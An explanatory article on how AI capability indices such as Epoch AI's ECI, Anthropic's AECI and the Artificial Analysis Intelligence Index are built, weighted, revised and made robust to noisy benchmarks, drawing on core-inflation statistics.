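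Taking a model's highest score on each benchmark is meant to capture the upper end of what it can do, which suits a safety assessment. But those scores can come from different settings, so a developer who always uses one setting may never get the combined performance that the ECI represents. In the early data, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 19% on FrontierMath at medium effort and 17% at high effort, although its overall ECI was higher at high effort. Taking the highest score also favours models that testers have run in many settings, because each extra run gives another chance of a lucky result. A company choosing a model for cheap, fast use is better served by results at the setting it will pay for.

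### How Anthropic's version differs

In April 2026, Anthropic's AECI covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Anthropic put the internal and public scores into one table and fitted them together so they would share a scale.

Few models and tests connect the two parts of that table. Anthropic calls the link sparse, which is another reason, besides the private benchmarks, not to compare AECI values directly with public ones. As in the earlier example where everything depended on Model B, an error in the few linking scores could move all the models known mainly from internal tests up or down relative to those known from public ones. This would hardly affect a comparison between two Claude models with plenty of internal scores, but it might substantially change a comparison between Claude and another company's model.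 A three-point lead over a rival on the AECI is therefore weaker evidence than a three-point gain over the previous Claude.

The AECI also treats settings differently from Epoch AI's index. Anthropic rates each configuration as a separate model and uses the highest-rated one when it draws a trend. Anthropic's figure therefore describes a single configuration that someone could run, while Epoch AI's can combine several.

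To estimate uncertainty, Anthropic refit the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reported the range that contained the middle 95% of the results. This range shows how much a score depends on which benchmarks are in the index. Epoch AI's interval keeps the benchmarks fixed and reflects the noise in the scores. Because the two intervals measure different kinds of uncertainty, a narrower one doesn't show that its index is more reliable.

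Claude Mythos Preview had a wide error bar because most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its largest source of uncertainty, since another reasonable choice could have given the model's strengths more or less weight. It used the capability benchmarks its staff regularly track, and acknowledges that this is also a selection. Outsiders can apply the same method to public scores, but they need the internal results to reproduce the AECI's values.

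### Are the intervals real?

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the ECI's even spacing comes from the statistical model's assumptions rather than the data. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Those sizes come from the logistic curve, which Epoch AI chose because it is conventional. Other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores just as well but would space the AI models differently.

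Lewis accepts that changing the curve would not alter the broad picture, and is more worried about benchmarks changing over time. Test designers aim for whatever separates current models. If new benchmarks separate models more sharply than old ones, scores on them will rise faster for the same real improvement. The fit can distinguish sharper tests from faster progress only by assuming that all benchmarks' curves have the same shape after shifting and stretching. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them. Lewis finds that the curves for benchmarks released from 2024 onwards are about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those for earlier ones. This does not prove that the scale is distorted, since newer tests may simply cover a narrower range of difficulty, but the distances will be right only if the fit handles the change correctly.

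One remedy would be to use only benchmarks with the same slope. Five points would then have the same effect on the odds of success on every benchmark, which is not true of WeirdML and ARC-AGI. But Lewis objects that even this scale would measure success at answering benchmark questions, and that nobody knows how this relates to ability at the work the questions represent. These problems are harder to solve because the ECI has only dozens of benchmarks and a few hundred models, whereas a test of human ability may have hundreds of questions that thousands of people have answered.

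Much of this criticism is right, and it matters most for claims about pace, such as slope ratios, which depend on the distances between models. It matters less for the index's other main use, predicting benchmark scores. Epoch AI points out that anyone can convert an ECI value into an expected score on a benchmark by putting that benchmark's difficulty and slope into the formula. The expected score doesn't depend on whether the points on the ECI scale are equally spaced. If somebody compressed the top half of the scale and adjusted each benchmark's curve to match, models' ECI values would change but their expected scores would stay the same.

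The conversion also gives ECI scores a concrete meaning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an ECI of 130, scored 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition maths problems, and 1% on FrontierMath. GPT-5 on medium effort, with an ECI of 150, scored 87% and 25%. The same 20-point difference in ECI came with a gain of 80 percentage points on OTIS Mock AIME but 24 on FrontierMath, which readers could not work out from the ECI alone.

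Ho and colleagues also converted capability into METR's time horizons, and found a closer relationship (an R² of 0.85) than a typical single benchmark gave (0.62). Their formula implies that the time horizon doubles about every 4.5 ECI points, close to Epoch AI's rule of thumb of five. The similarity to the doubling of odds in the worked example is a coincidence. METR's time horizons are now one of the 59 benchmarks in the ECI, so future agreement between the two will be weaker evidence that either is right.

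Expected scores are averages, so models with the same ECI can score very differently on a single benchmark. In the early data, Claude Opus 4.1 without extended thinking, o3-mini on medium effort and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash all had an ECI of about 138.6, but they scored 40%, 64% and 73% respectively on OTIS Mock AIME. Anyone whose decision depends on competition maths would have to run that test.

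## Building an index by choosing weights

Epoch AI's program works out each benchmark's influence from the scores themselves. An index maker can instead decide in advance how much each test should count, as Artificial Analysis does for its Intelligence Index. The firm divides each category's 25% share between two or three tests. These are the weights that Artificial Analysis uses in version 5.0.1, from November 2026:

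| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Complete tasks from long business projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out workflows across simulated business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Make changes to real open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do computing tasks by typing commands | 10% |
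| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out research workflows by typing commands | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions without making things up | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer expert questions from a cleaned-up Humanity's Last Exam | 10% |

The firm runs the tests itself, so it has far fewer missing scores than Epoch AI. It multiplies a model's score on each test by the test's weight and adds up the results. The amount a single task can add to the index varies widely between tests. CritPt's hard subset has 40 problems, and a model gains a quarter of a point for each one it solves every time. A model would have to answer 75 more of AA-Omniscience's 3,000 questions correctly to gain as much from accuracy.

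### Turning ratings and wrong answers into scores

AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis converts to a number between 0 and 1 before including it in the average. It subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, then raises any negative result to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1. GPT-5.5 on medium effort has a fixed rating of 1,000, so its score is 500 / 2,000, or 25%. A model rated 1,100 scores 30%. At a weight of 15%, those extra 100 Elo points add 0.75 points to the index.

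The divisor is effectively a second weight. If the firm divided by 1,000 instead of 2,000, the same Elo gap would count twice as much, even though AA-Briefcase's weight in the table would still be 15%.

Elo ratings also shift when new models enter the comparison. To keep old index scores stable, Artificial Analysis freezes the rating it uses for each model when it adds that model to the index. The rating on the model's page can keep changing, so recalculating the index score from the published components may give a slightly different result (Raschka, 2026).

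AA-Omniscience contributes two scores. Accuracy, which has a weight of 10%, is the share of all questions the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis subtracts this rate from 100% and gives the result a weight of 5%.

Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly, gets a quarter wrong and declines the rest. Its accuracy and its hallucination rate are both 50%, so it earns 5 index points for accuracy and 2.5 for non-hallucination. Guessing on one more question would raise its expected index score only if it had a better than two-in-three chance of being right. If only accuracy counted, any guess would be worth making. Oddly, a model that declined every question would still earn 5 index points for a perfect non-hallucination rate.

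This small component can have a large effect. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 53, six points more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). The hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%, which at a 5% weight accounts for about two of the six points. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has twice the weight, but the rise in that score from 40% to 59% added slightly less. A test's influence on a ranking depends on both its stated weight and how far apart the models' scores are.

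### How weights can reverse a ranking

Consider two invented models, A and B, with these category scores:

| Model | Knowledge work | Coding | Science | General | Index with equal weights | Index with weights of 40/30/20/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 55 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 57.5 | 55 |

With equal weights, B leads by 2.5 points. If knowledge work counts for 40%, coding for 30%, science for 20% and general for 10%, A leads by 5 points. Starting from equal weights, moving just 6 percentage points of weight from general to knowledge work is enough to put A ahead.

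Equal weights are also a choice, because they depend on how someone drew the categories. Terminal-Bench-Science tests scientific work, but the model does it by typing commands, so Artificial Analysis could have put it under coding. CritPt would then have been the only science test, and with four equally weighted categories, its weight would have been 25% instead of 10%.

If one model beats another in every category, no set of positive weights can reverse the order. Otherwise, an analyst should recalculate the index with several reasonable sets of weights and check whether the same model still leads. The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recommend this kind of sensitivity test in their *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a standard guide to building indices of national performance.

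### Weights for particular professions

Artificial Analysis also publishes six indices for fields such as law and healthcare. They mostly reuse tests from the main index but weight them differently, and they test factual knowledge with questions from the relevant field. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* explains that the weights reflect how often each capability appears in the field's real tasks, based on a taxonomy like O*NET, a US government database of occupations.

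The indices differ most in what counts toward the score. Using business apps makes up 35% of the strategy and operations index but only 5% of the legal one. The indices also differ widely in how much made-up answers affect the score. The last column below repeats the earlier example for every index, with a model's hallucination rate rising from 10% to 50%.

| Index | Weight on non-hallucination | Change in the index |
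|---|---|---|
| Main Intelligence Index | 5% | −2 points |
| Legal | 15% | −6 points |
| Finance and accounting | 15% | −6 points |
| Healthcare and medical | 10% | −4 points |
| Strategy and operations | 5% | −2 points |
| Engineering | 0% | none |
| Economics | 0% | none |

Frequency is a sensible basis for estimating how useful a model will be, but a poor guide to how much harm a mistake would do. An invented drug dose can be worse than an invented case citation, yet non-hallucination has less weight in the healthcare index than in the legal one. A hospital could reasonably raise that weight and recalculate the index. An index can also cover less of a field than its name implies. A quarter of the legal index comes from AA-Briefcase, a test of general business projects, and the index leaves out Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that the firm runs separately.

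### Whether strengths should make up for weaknesses

All these indices use an arithmetic average, so a gain on one test can fully offset a loss on another. The weights determine how large a gain is needed. If the first category has a weight of 40% and the last has 10%, one extra point in the first makes up for four lost points in the last. The OECD handbook stresses that weights in such an average are trade-offs, not measures of each component's importance.

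A geometric average limits this compensation. For four equally weighted scores, it is the fourth root of their product. The handbook compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with one that scores 6 on all of them. Both countries have an arithmetic average of 6, but their geometric averages are 2.1 and 6.

The difference is smaller for a typical AI model. Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 with scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. The arithmetic average is about 26, which matches the official total, and the geometric average is 23.7. Three more points in any category would add 0.75 to the arithmetic average. The geometric average would rise by about 1.3 if those points were in science, the model's weakest category, and by 0.4 if they were in knowledge work, its strongest.

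Geometric averaging therefore suits a user who needs every skill at once, such as a company that wants one model for all its staff. But a single zero makes the whole index zero, which is a serious drawback for AI tests. A model with an Elo rating of 500 or less on AA-Briefcase would have an index of zero, however well it did on the other tests. Chance also affects the index far too much when a score is near zero, because a rise from 1% to 2% on CritPt would lift the index by the same proportion as a rise from 40% to 80%.

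A minimum requirement is often simpler. The hospital could reject every model with a hallucination rate above 20% and rank the rest by an arithmetic average. Several tests in the Artificial Analysis index already apply strict rules of this kind to individual tasks, though the index does not apply them to whole tests. On AutomationBench-AA, a model that breaks any guardrail gets zero for that task, and on GDP.pdf an attempt counts only if it meets every criterion.

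A safety reviewer needs to look at the highest score by itself, because neither average is suitable for detecting a model that is dangerous in just one area. A model with scores of 95, 10, 10 and 10 has an arithmetic average of about 31 and a geometric average of about 18. The geometric average hides the exceptional skill even more because it penalises imbalance.

### What changed between versions

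Artificial Analysis published nine versions of its index between January and November 2026, counting minor updates. The larger revisions changed both the tests and the weights:

| Version | Removed | Added or upgraded | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), AIME 2025 (competition maths), LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | GDPval-AA (work tasks from 44 occupations), AA-Omniscience, CritPt | Four categories at 25% each |
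| 4.1, June | IFBench (following instructions) | Harder versions of Terminal-Bench and a customer-service test, and a revised GDPval-AA | 34% for agents, 24% for coding, 24% for scientific reasoning, 18% for general |
| 4.2, September | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GDPval-AA falls from 20% to 10% |
| 4.3, September | The customer-service test | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Unchanged, with the new tests taking over the old ones' shares |
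| 5.0, October | GDPval-AA, SciCode (scientific programming), AA-LCR (long documents), the original Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, the hard subset of CritPt v2 | Four categories at 25% each |

Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench from its index in June and GPQA Diamond in September because both were saturated. In version 4.2, it also made the index harder to game by doubling the weight on tests with private questions or answers, to 40%, because developers cannot easily tune a model for material they have never seen.

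The firm had held back that update to keep the index stable during several big model launches, then decided that the frontier was moving too fast to wait. Both concerns were reasonable, since an index that never changes becomes saturated and frequent changes make progress hard to follow. By version 5.0, none of the tests from version 4.0 remained in its original form.

Some revisions lower scores by design. To create CritPt's hard subset, Artificial Analysis removed the 30 of 70 problems that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. A model that solves those 30 and half of the other 40 scores 71% on the full set and 50% on the hard subset. If CritPt has a 10% weight in the index, switching to the hard subset lowers the model's index score by about two points, even though its capabilities haven't changed.

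### Why a stronger model can have a lower score

Claude Opus 4.8 took first place in May 2026 with a score of 61.4 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On June 16, the same model scored 56 under version 4.1 of the index. By late October its score was 42, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Claude Opus 4.8 (Max)*. Its score had fallen by 19 points since May, although the model itself had not become worse.

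Under the nearly identical rules of versions 4.3 and 4.3.2, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53 and Opus 4.8 scored 42. But Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gave Astra 57 in early November, and someone comparing that with Opus 4.8's original 61.4 would conclude that Astra, the newer model, was weaker.

A new version of the index can raise or lower a model's score. Astra rose from 53 to 57 when version 5.0 replaced 4.3. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in August but later dropped to 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5*. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reports that the top score fell from 73 to 50 with version 4.0, the largest known drop in the top score.

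These breaks could undermine a safety rule. Suppose a company had decided in May to give extra review to any model scoring above 60. Opus 4.8 would have received it, but Astra, a more capable model, would not have in November. A rule based on this index should specify the version, or set the threshold relative to a reference model and require new scores for both models.

### Rescoring and linking

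The most reliable way to keep scores comparable after an index changes is to rerun the old models under the new rules. For a minor update in August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced all its published scores, and most models moved by less than a point. The largest increase was 2.7 points, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. The update mainly changed the AI models that grade the answers, so even a revision with no new subject matter can shift scores enough to change a close ranking.

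Rescoring takes time and money. Testing Opus 4.8 cost an average of $1.78 per task in June and $4.08 under the October rules. Companies also withdraw old models, and outsiders can then no longer test them. On November 2, soon after version 5.0 appeared, Raschka found new totals for only 15 of the 87 gallery models that had a matching Artificial Analysis page.

Where rescoring is impossible, an analyst can link two versions through models that have scores under both, much as statisticians do when they update the basket of goods in a price index. Between versions 4.0 and 4.1, Opus 4.8 fell from 61.4 to 56 and GPT-5.5 from 60.2 to 55, an average drop of 5.3 points. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 under version 4.1, so its estimated score under version 4.0 is about 65. Six days before the change, Artificial Analysis reported that Fable 5 was nearly five points ahead of any other company's best model.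 If that rival was still GPT-5.5, Fable 5's actual score under version 4.0 was also about 65, which matches the estimate.

A constant adjustment worked because all three models were close together. Over a wider range, the new version may stretch or squeeze the scale. Suppose a weak model scores 40 under the old rules and 20 under the new ones, and a strong model scores 60 and 50. The gap between them has grown from 20 points to 30, so each old point corresponds to 1.5 new ones. If a later model scores 65 under the new rules, it is 15 new points above the strong model. That equals 10 old points, so its old-scale score is 70. Adding back the strong model's 10-point drop would instead give 75.

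Even the more careful estimate assumes that the relationship continues beyond the strongest model with both scores, which is usually where the newest frontier models are. Errors also build up over several revisions. If each link has a typical error of one point and the errors are independent, a chain of four links has a typical error of two points.

Linking cannot undo a change in what the index measures. When version 4.2 came out on September 4, Claude Fable 5.1 was in first place and Astra was four points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Five days later, version 4.3 introduced two new tests, and Astra scored highest on both. Astra was then tied with Fable 5.1 and six points ahead of Sol. A straight-line conversion would have kept the models in the same order, with Fable 5.1 ahead.

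### When to prefer stated weights

Stated weights are better when the user knows what matters and can test every candidate on all of it, because a fitted index like the ECI doesn't let the user choose the weights. For example, a company choosing a model for office work could give knowledge work 70% of the weight and each other category 10%, which would raise Mistral Large 4's score from 26 to 34.8.

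Hallucination seems to follow general ability only loosely. GPT-5.6 Sol had a hallucination rate of 92%, compared with about 36% for Opus 4.8, although Sol was the stronger model on the autumn versions of the index. (Artificial Analysis changed the grader between the two measurements, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.) A method that estimates a single general ability would therefore probably give hallucination little weight. With stated weights, a user can count it as heavily as the job requires.

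Stated weights also make a result easier to explain and challenge. Anyone can trace two of Astra's six extra points to fewer made-up answers and argue that made-up answers should have counted for more or less. But developers can also see which tests carry the most weight and concentrate on them, so private questions are especially valuable in this kind of index.

A fitted index is usually better for comparing models released years apart, because a stated-weight index needs rescoring or linking after every major revision. Artificial Analysis scores can safely be read as a trend only if they all come from the same version of the index.

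## Removing or damping volatile benchmarks

A swing on one benchmark can move an index by more than the gap between two leading models. An analyst who suspects the swing does not reflect a lasting change in capability can remove the benchmark or reduce its influence. Whether this improves the index depends on why the score moved.

### Why scores move when capability doesn't

Many benchmarks are short. HumanEval, a coding test, has 164 problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated that if two models score around 50% on it, with one attempt per problem, their scores must differ by 11 percentage points to be statistically distinguishable when the analyst treats them as unrelated. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, because both face the same easy and hard problems. Also averaging many attempts at each problem lowers it to 2 to 4 points.

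Wang separates two sources of noise. *Data noise* comes from the choice of questions, since another equally good set might have suited one model better. *Prediction noise* comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently each time. Prediction noise is usually larger, and testers can reduce it by running the model more times on the same questions, though this doesn't reduce data noise. In one comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the data error was about a sixth of the prediction error, so averaging 36 attempts at each question would have cut the total error to about a quarter.

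A single run can easily mislead. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), models' results over 30 runs overlapped so much that one run of each could have reversed their order. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 science questions, with different prompts and sampling settings. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but scores varied about as much between runs with the same prompt and settings.

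Changes to the test software can have larger effects, especially when a model works as an agent that writes and runs programs. Such a model needs a computer to work on and a *scaffold*, the software that gives it instructions and tools. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six sets of limits on memory and processing power. Under the strictest limits, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut these failures to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed because the model would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Still more resources made the test easier by letting the model install large software packages and run heavier programs. The score without limits was 6 points higher than under the strictest limits.

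| What the testers changed | Benchmark | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on memory and processing power | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6 points |
| Five times as much memory | SWE-bench | 1.5 points |
| Scaffold, for GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified | up to 11% |
| Scaffold, for Kimi K2 Thinking | SWE-bench Verified | up to 15% |
| Programming interface, for a MiniMax model | tau-bench (customer service) | 23 points |

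MiniMax reported the last figure itself, and it is exceptional. Anthropic recommends scepticism about any gap below 3 points on agentic coding tests unless the setups match. Effort settings also affect scores, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's two ECI scores showed, and testers may not get the setting they ask for. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock through an intermediary, the effort setting was not passed on correctly, and the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

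Wrong answer keys are another cause, as in the first version of FrontierMath. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 for the second version, released in June 2026, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board while rankings stayed broadly similar.

Leaked answers can raise a score without making the model more capable. Developers may accidentally include test questions in training data, and *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a guide to reading developers' launch results, warns that it is very difficult to guarantee they haven't. An agent with web access may also find the answers during the test, so evaluators have to keep updating a list of blocked sites. The effect is hard to measure because evaluators need an equally difficult set of unleaked questions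 for comparison.

A model's Elo rating can change even if the model gives no new answers, for example when new rivals are added or the reference model's rating is reset. If Artificial Analysis raised its reference model's rating from 1,000 to 1,100, every rating that was not frozen would also rise by 100, which would add at most 0.75 points to a model's index score. Wang adds that error bars on Elo ratings are not enough to determine how two similar models compare, because each rating combines results from their direct contests with results against all other models.

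### Repairing a benchmark before removing it

Several of these problems can be addressed without removing the benchmark from the index. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set new time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. They also removed eight of the 74 tasks and revised 20, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. The faulty first version of FrontierMath is still in the ECI, with adjusted scores. If a model has results on both versions, Epoch AI uses only those from the corrected version.

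Removing only the noisy parts of a benchmark can work better than removing all of it. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured how widely a benchmark spreads models' scores (signal) and how much one model's score fluctuates near the end of training (noise). They tested whether a benchmark's ranking of small models predicted the ranking of larger models trained on the same data. The ratio of signal to noise was a good indicator of whether it did, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither measure was a good indicator by itself. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios improved the predictions by 2.6% over using the whole exam.

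The ratio also helped locate bad questions. Twenty MMLU subjects had errors in at least 5% of their questions, and half of these were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. The exact gains may not carry over to frontier releases, since Heineman and colleagues studied much smaller models and only the noise during training. But their method gives index makers a reason to inspect a benchmark's parts before discarding it.

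### Five ways to reduce a benchmark's influence

Suppose a new model gains 2, 3, 3, 4 and 18 points over its predecessor on five equally weighted benchmarks. The mean gain is 6, although four of the five gains are 4 or less. An analyst could apply any of these filters:

| Method | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed exclusion | Leave out the benchmarks on a list written in advance, here the fifth | 12 / 4 = 3 |
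| Median | Sort the gains and take the middle one | 3 |
| Trimmed mean | Sort the gains, drop the lowest and highest, and average the rest | 10 / 3 = 3.3 |
| Inverse-variance weighting | Weight each benchmark by 1 / (typical error)², here with errors of 1 point on four benchmarks and 3 on the fifth | 14 / 4.11 = 3.4 |
| Smoothing over time | Average this release's mean gain with those of the two before it, here 3 and 3 | (3 + 3 + 6) / 3 = 4 |

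Fixed exclusion works only if someone predicted which benchmark would distort the average. If the exclusion list had contained the benchmark that gained 2 points, the result would have been 28 / 4 = 7, which is further from the other gains than the plain mean is. The median and trimmed mean don't require this prediction. If the benchmarks have unequal weights, the analyst sorts the gains from lowest to highest and adds up the weights in that order. The median is the gain at which the running sum reaches half the total weight. For a trimmed mean, the analyst removes a set share of the total weight from each end of the sorted gains.

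Inverse-variance weighting, by contrast, gives the fifth benchmark's 18 little weight because the benchmark's scores are noisy, regardless of how much they rose. If it were instead the most precise test, with a typical error of half a point, it would get four times the weight of each other benchmark, and the average would be 10.5. That is reasonable if random error is the only concern, but a very precise test can still have a wrong answer key.

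This method can also give far too much weight to a saturated benchmark, because its scores barely vary between runs. If every leading model scores 97%, the benchmark pulls the measured gain towards zero. To avoid this, the analyst can first convert scores to a common capability scale, where error bars widen near saturation, as in the FrontierMath example from *A benchmark is a sensor*.

Smoothing works best on errors that reverse. If 15 of the 18 points were luck, the next model might score 12 points lower on the fifth benchmark and gain 3 on each of the others. The mean gain would then be 0, and the three-release average would return to 3. If the jump was permanent and later gains went back to 3, the average would stay at 4 for three releases before falling to 3. It would not reflect the full jump until two releases after the model that made it, too late for a decision about that model.

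### A grading change or a new skill

Part of an 18-point gain could come from a change to the benchmark. Suppose the old model scored 40 on the fifth benchmark, the maintainers then corrected the benchmark's answer key, and the new model scored 58. A tester can regrade the old model's saved answers with the new key. If the old model now gets 52, the correction accounts for 12 of the 18 points and the real gain is 6. The gains on the five benchmarks then total 18 points, for a mean of 3.6. The trimmed mean of 3.3 was close to this without any regrading, while the headline figure of 6 was far too high.

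Now suppose nobody changed the test, and the new model has learned to break into well-defended computer systems. Regrading leaves the old model at 40, so all 18 points are real. The median is still 3 and the trimmed mean 3.3, so someone who saw only those figures would think this was a routine release. The analyst would have removed the most important result because it was unusual. This is dangerous for a safety decision because one exceptional skill may be the reason to restrict a model, as it was for Claude Mythos Preview.

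Testers cannot tell from the five gains alone which explanation is right, so a statistical filter cannot replace an investigation. If regrading rules out errors in the answer key, testers can run both models with the same software and settings, then try them on private questions that measure the same skill. A gain that remains after these checks is probably real. Large gains for many older models after a correction, as with FrontierMath, would suggest that the change came from the test instead.

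### What inflation researchers found

Economists have compared these filters for decades. *Measuring Core Inflation* (Bryan and Cecchetti, 1994) argued for the median and trimmed mean using a simple model of how firms set prices. Changing a price costs money, so after firms set their prices for the period, only those hit by large shocks change them again. If most of those shocks push prices up, average inflation jumps temporarily, although most firms are still following the underlying trend. The middle of the distribution of price changes is then a better guide to the trend than the average.

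They tested this on 36 components of the US consumer price index from 1967 to 1992. For forecasts beginning in 1980, the typical errors, in percentage points of annual inflation, were:

| Measure used to predict inflation | Over one year | Over three years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline (all prices) | 2.25 | 3.07 | 3.82 |
| Excluding food and energy | 2.58 | 3.41 | 4.25 |
| Weighted median | 2.08 | 2.80 | 3.49 |
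| Trimmed mean | 2.21 | 2.99 | 3.74 |

The median forecast inflation best, and excluding food and energy made forecasts worse than using the full index. Even the best forecasts were poor, given that inflation averaged only about 4% over these periods. The fixed list of exclusions discarded steady prices along with volatile ones. Food away from home had the median price change in 9.7% of months, compared with the 5.4% expected by chance, yet the usual core index excluded it as food.

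Later studies are less one-sided. In *Comparing Two Measures of Core Inflation*, Luciani and Trezzi (2019) of the Federal Reserve made 157 forecasts using only the data available at the time. Both core and trimmed mean inflation predicted better than headline inflation, and neither clearly beat the other. The trimmed mean handled unexpected outliers better. After the September 11 attacks, the price index for life insurance fell by 55% in one month and rose by 121% in the next, ending almost where it began. Core inflation did not exclude life insurance, so it swung sharply too.

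In *Extending the Range of Robust PCE Inflation Measures*, Ocampo, Schoenle and Smith (2025) studied data from 1970 to 2024, including several periods of high inflation. They found that core inflation's typical error in tracking the current trend was 21% to 65% higher than the errors of the trimmed mean and median. No amount of trimming was best for every period and purpose. Many choices performed equally well on average but differed by half a percentage point or more in a given month. The range across these choices tracked the trend better than any single one, with an error 15% smaller.

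The main weakness of trimming is that it discards large increases even when they are the start of a new trend. The Dallas Fed's trimmed mean drops 24% of spending from the bottom of the distribution of price changes and 31% from the top. It drops more from the top because extreme falls were more pronounced than extreme rises in the decades used for calibration. In 2021 the extremes were mostly increases. Headline and core inflation passed 3% in April, but the trimmed mean did not until November. Atkinson, Dolmas and Zarutskie, in *Skewness warrants caution as Trimmed Mean PCE inflation eases*, report that headline inflation usually moves towards the trimmed mean after the two diverge, but has moved towards core when large increases dominate.

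In August 2026 the Dallas Fed economists Atkinson, Dolmas and Zarutskie tested a version that trims 19% from the bottom and 20% from the top. *Alternative Trimmed Mean PCE inflation measure better tracked price surge* reports that this version responded sooner in 2021 but did not predict inflation better in every period. For the year to June 2026 it put inflation at 2.6%, compared with 2.2% for the original, so the choice of how much to trim noticeably changed the apparent trend.

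Medians and trimmed means seem to track the current trend better than a fixed list does, but the evidence on forecasting is mixed. The failure in 2021 is the most relevant part of this record for AI, because an analyst looking for an acceleration is trying to detect the same kind of turning point.

### Where the analogy with inflation fails

Petrol prices often fall back after a spike, so an economist who ignores the spike may lose little. But AI capability gains usually persist, since new models can generally do what their predecessors could. If an analyst trims away each new skill when it appears, the index permanently omits those gains.

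Suppose an index tracks five benchmarks over five releases. In each release, a different benchmark rises by 18 points and the other four rise by 3, so by the end every benchmark has risen by 18 + 4 × 3 = 30 points. The mean gain is 6 points per release, which adds up to the correct total of 30. The median and trimmed mean are both 3 points per release, which adds up to only 15. An index built from either of those would show half the progress that occurred on every benchmark.

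EconSnapshot's *Reading Inflation Through the Trimmed Mean* (2026) calls the risk of discarding the "leading edge of tomorrow's trend" the deepest objection to trimming, but challenges the assumption behind it for prices. The objection is much stronger for AI, where progress may often come in occasional leaps with few large falls.

A gain can last without being real, however. A corrected answer key raises scores permanently, and leaked answers may help every later model. An economist can wait to see whether a price spike reverses, but an AI analyst who waits may see the score stay high whether or not the models have improved.

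Benchmark points also lack a common unit. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* compares this to a funhouse mirror, which stretches some parts of a picture and squeezes others. Inflation statisticians can compare percentage changes in prices, but equal point gains on two benchmarks may represent different amounts of progress. Using the ECI slopes for ARC-AGI and WeirdML, an 18-point rise on ARC-AGI, from 41% to 59%, corresponds to about 3.5 ECI points, while a 4-point rise on WeirdML, from 48% to 52%, corresponds to about 2. Converting gains to a common scale before trimming can make an apparent outlier look ordinary.

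AI benchmarks also provide much less data than consumer prices do. The Dallas Fed chose its original trimming shares using 32 years of monthly changes, and its current measure covers 177 spending categories. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has nine tests, and benchmarks typically saturate within a few years. An analyst therefore has little evidence for choosing one trimming share over another, and removing even one or two tests can substantially change what the index covers.

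### A rule for exclusions

An index maker should decide which benchmarks to exclude before seeing the scores that decision will affect. The published rule should name each excluded benchmark, give the reason and set a date for reconsidering it. The rule should apply equally to rises and falls in scores, since a developer could otherwise drop only embarrassing results, or a critic only impressive ones. For the same reason, an index maker that uses a trimmed mean should decide in advance what share of scores to trim.

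The reason for an exclusion should compare noise with the differences the benchmark needs to detect. Suppose repeated runs of one model typically vary by 4 points, and successive models differ by about 3. The typical error in a comparison of single runs is 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points, so the benchmark is nearly useless for this purpose. Averaging 16 independent runs of each model would reduce the run-to-run error to about 1.4 points. If the index maker can afford those runs, it may not need to exclude the benchmark. (Leaving out whole families of benchmarks to test an index's robustness is a separate exercise.)

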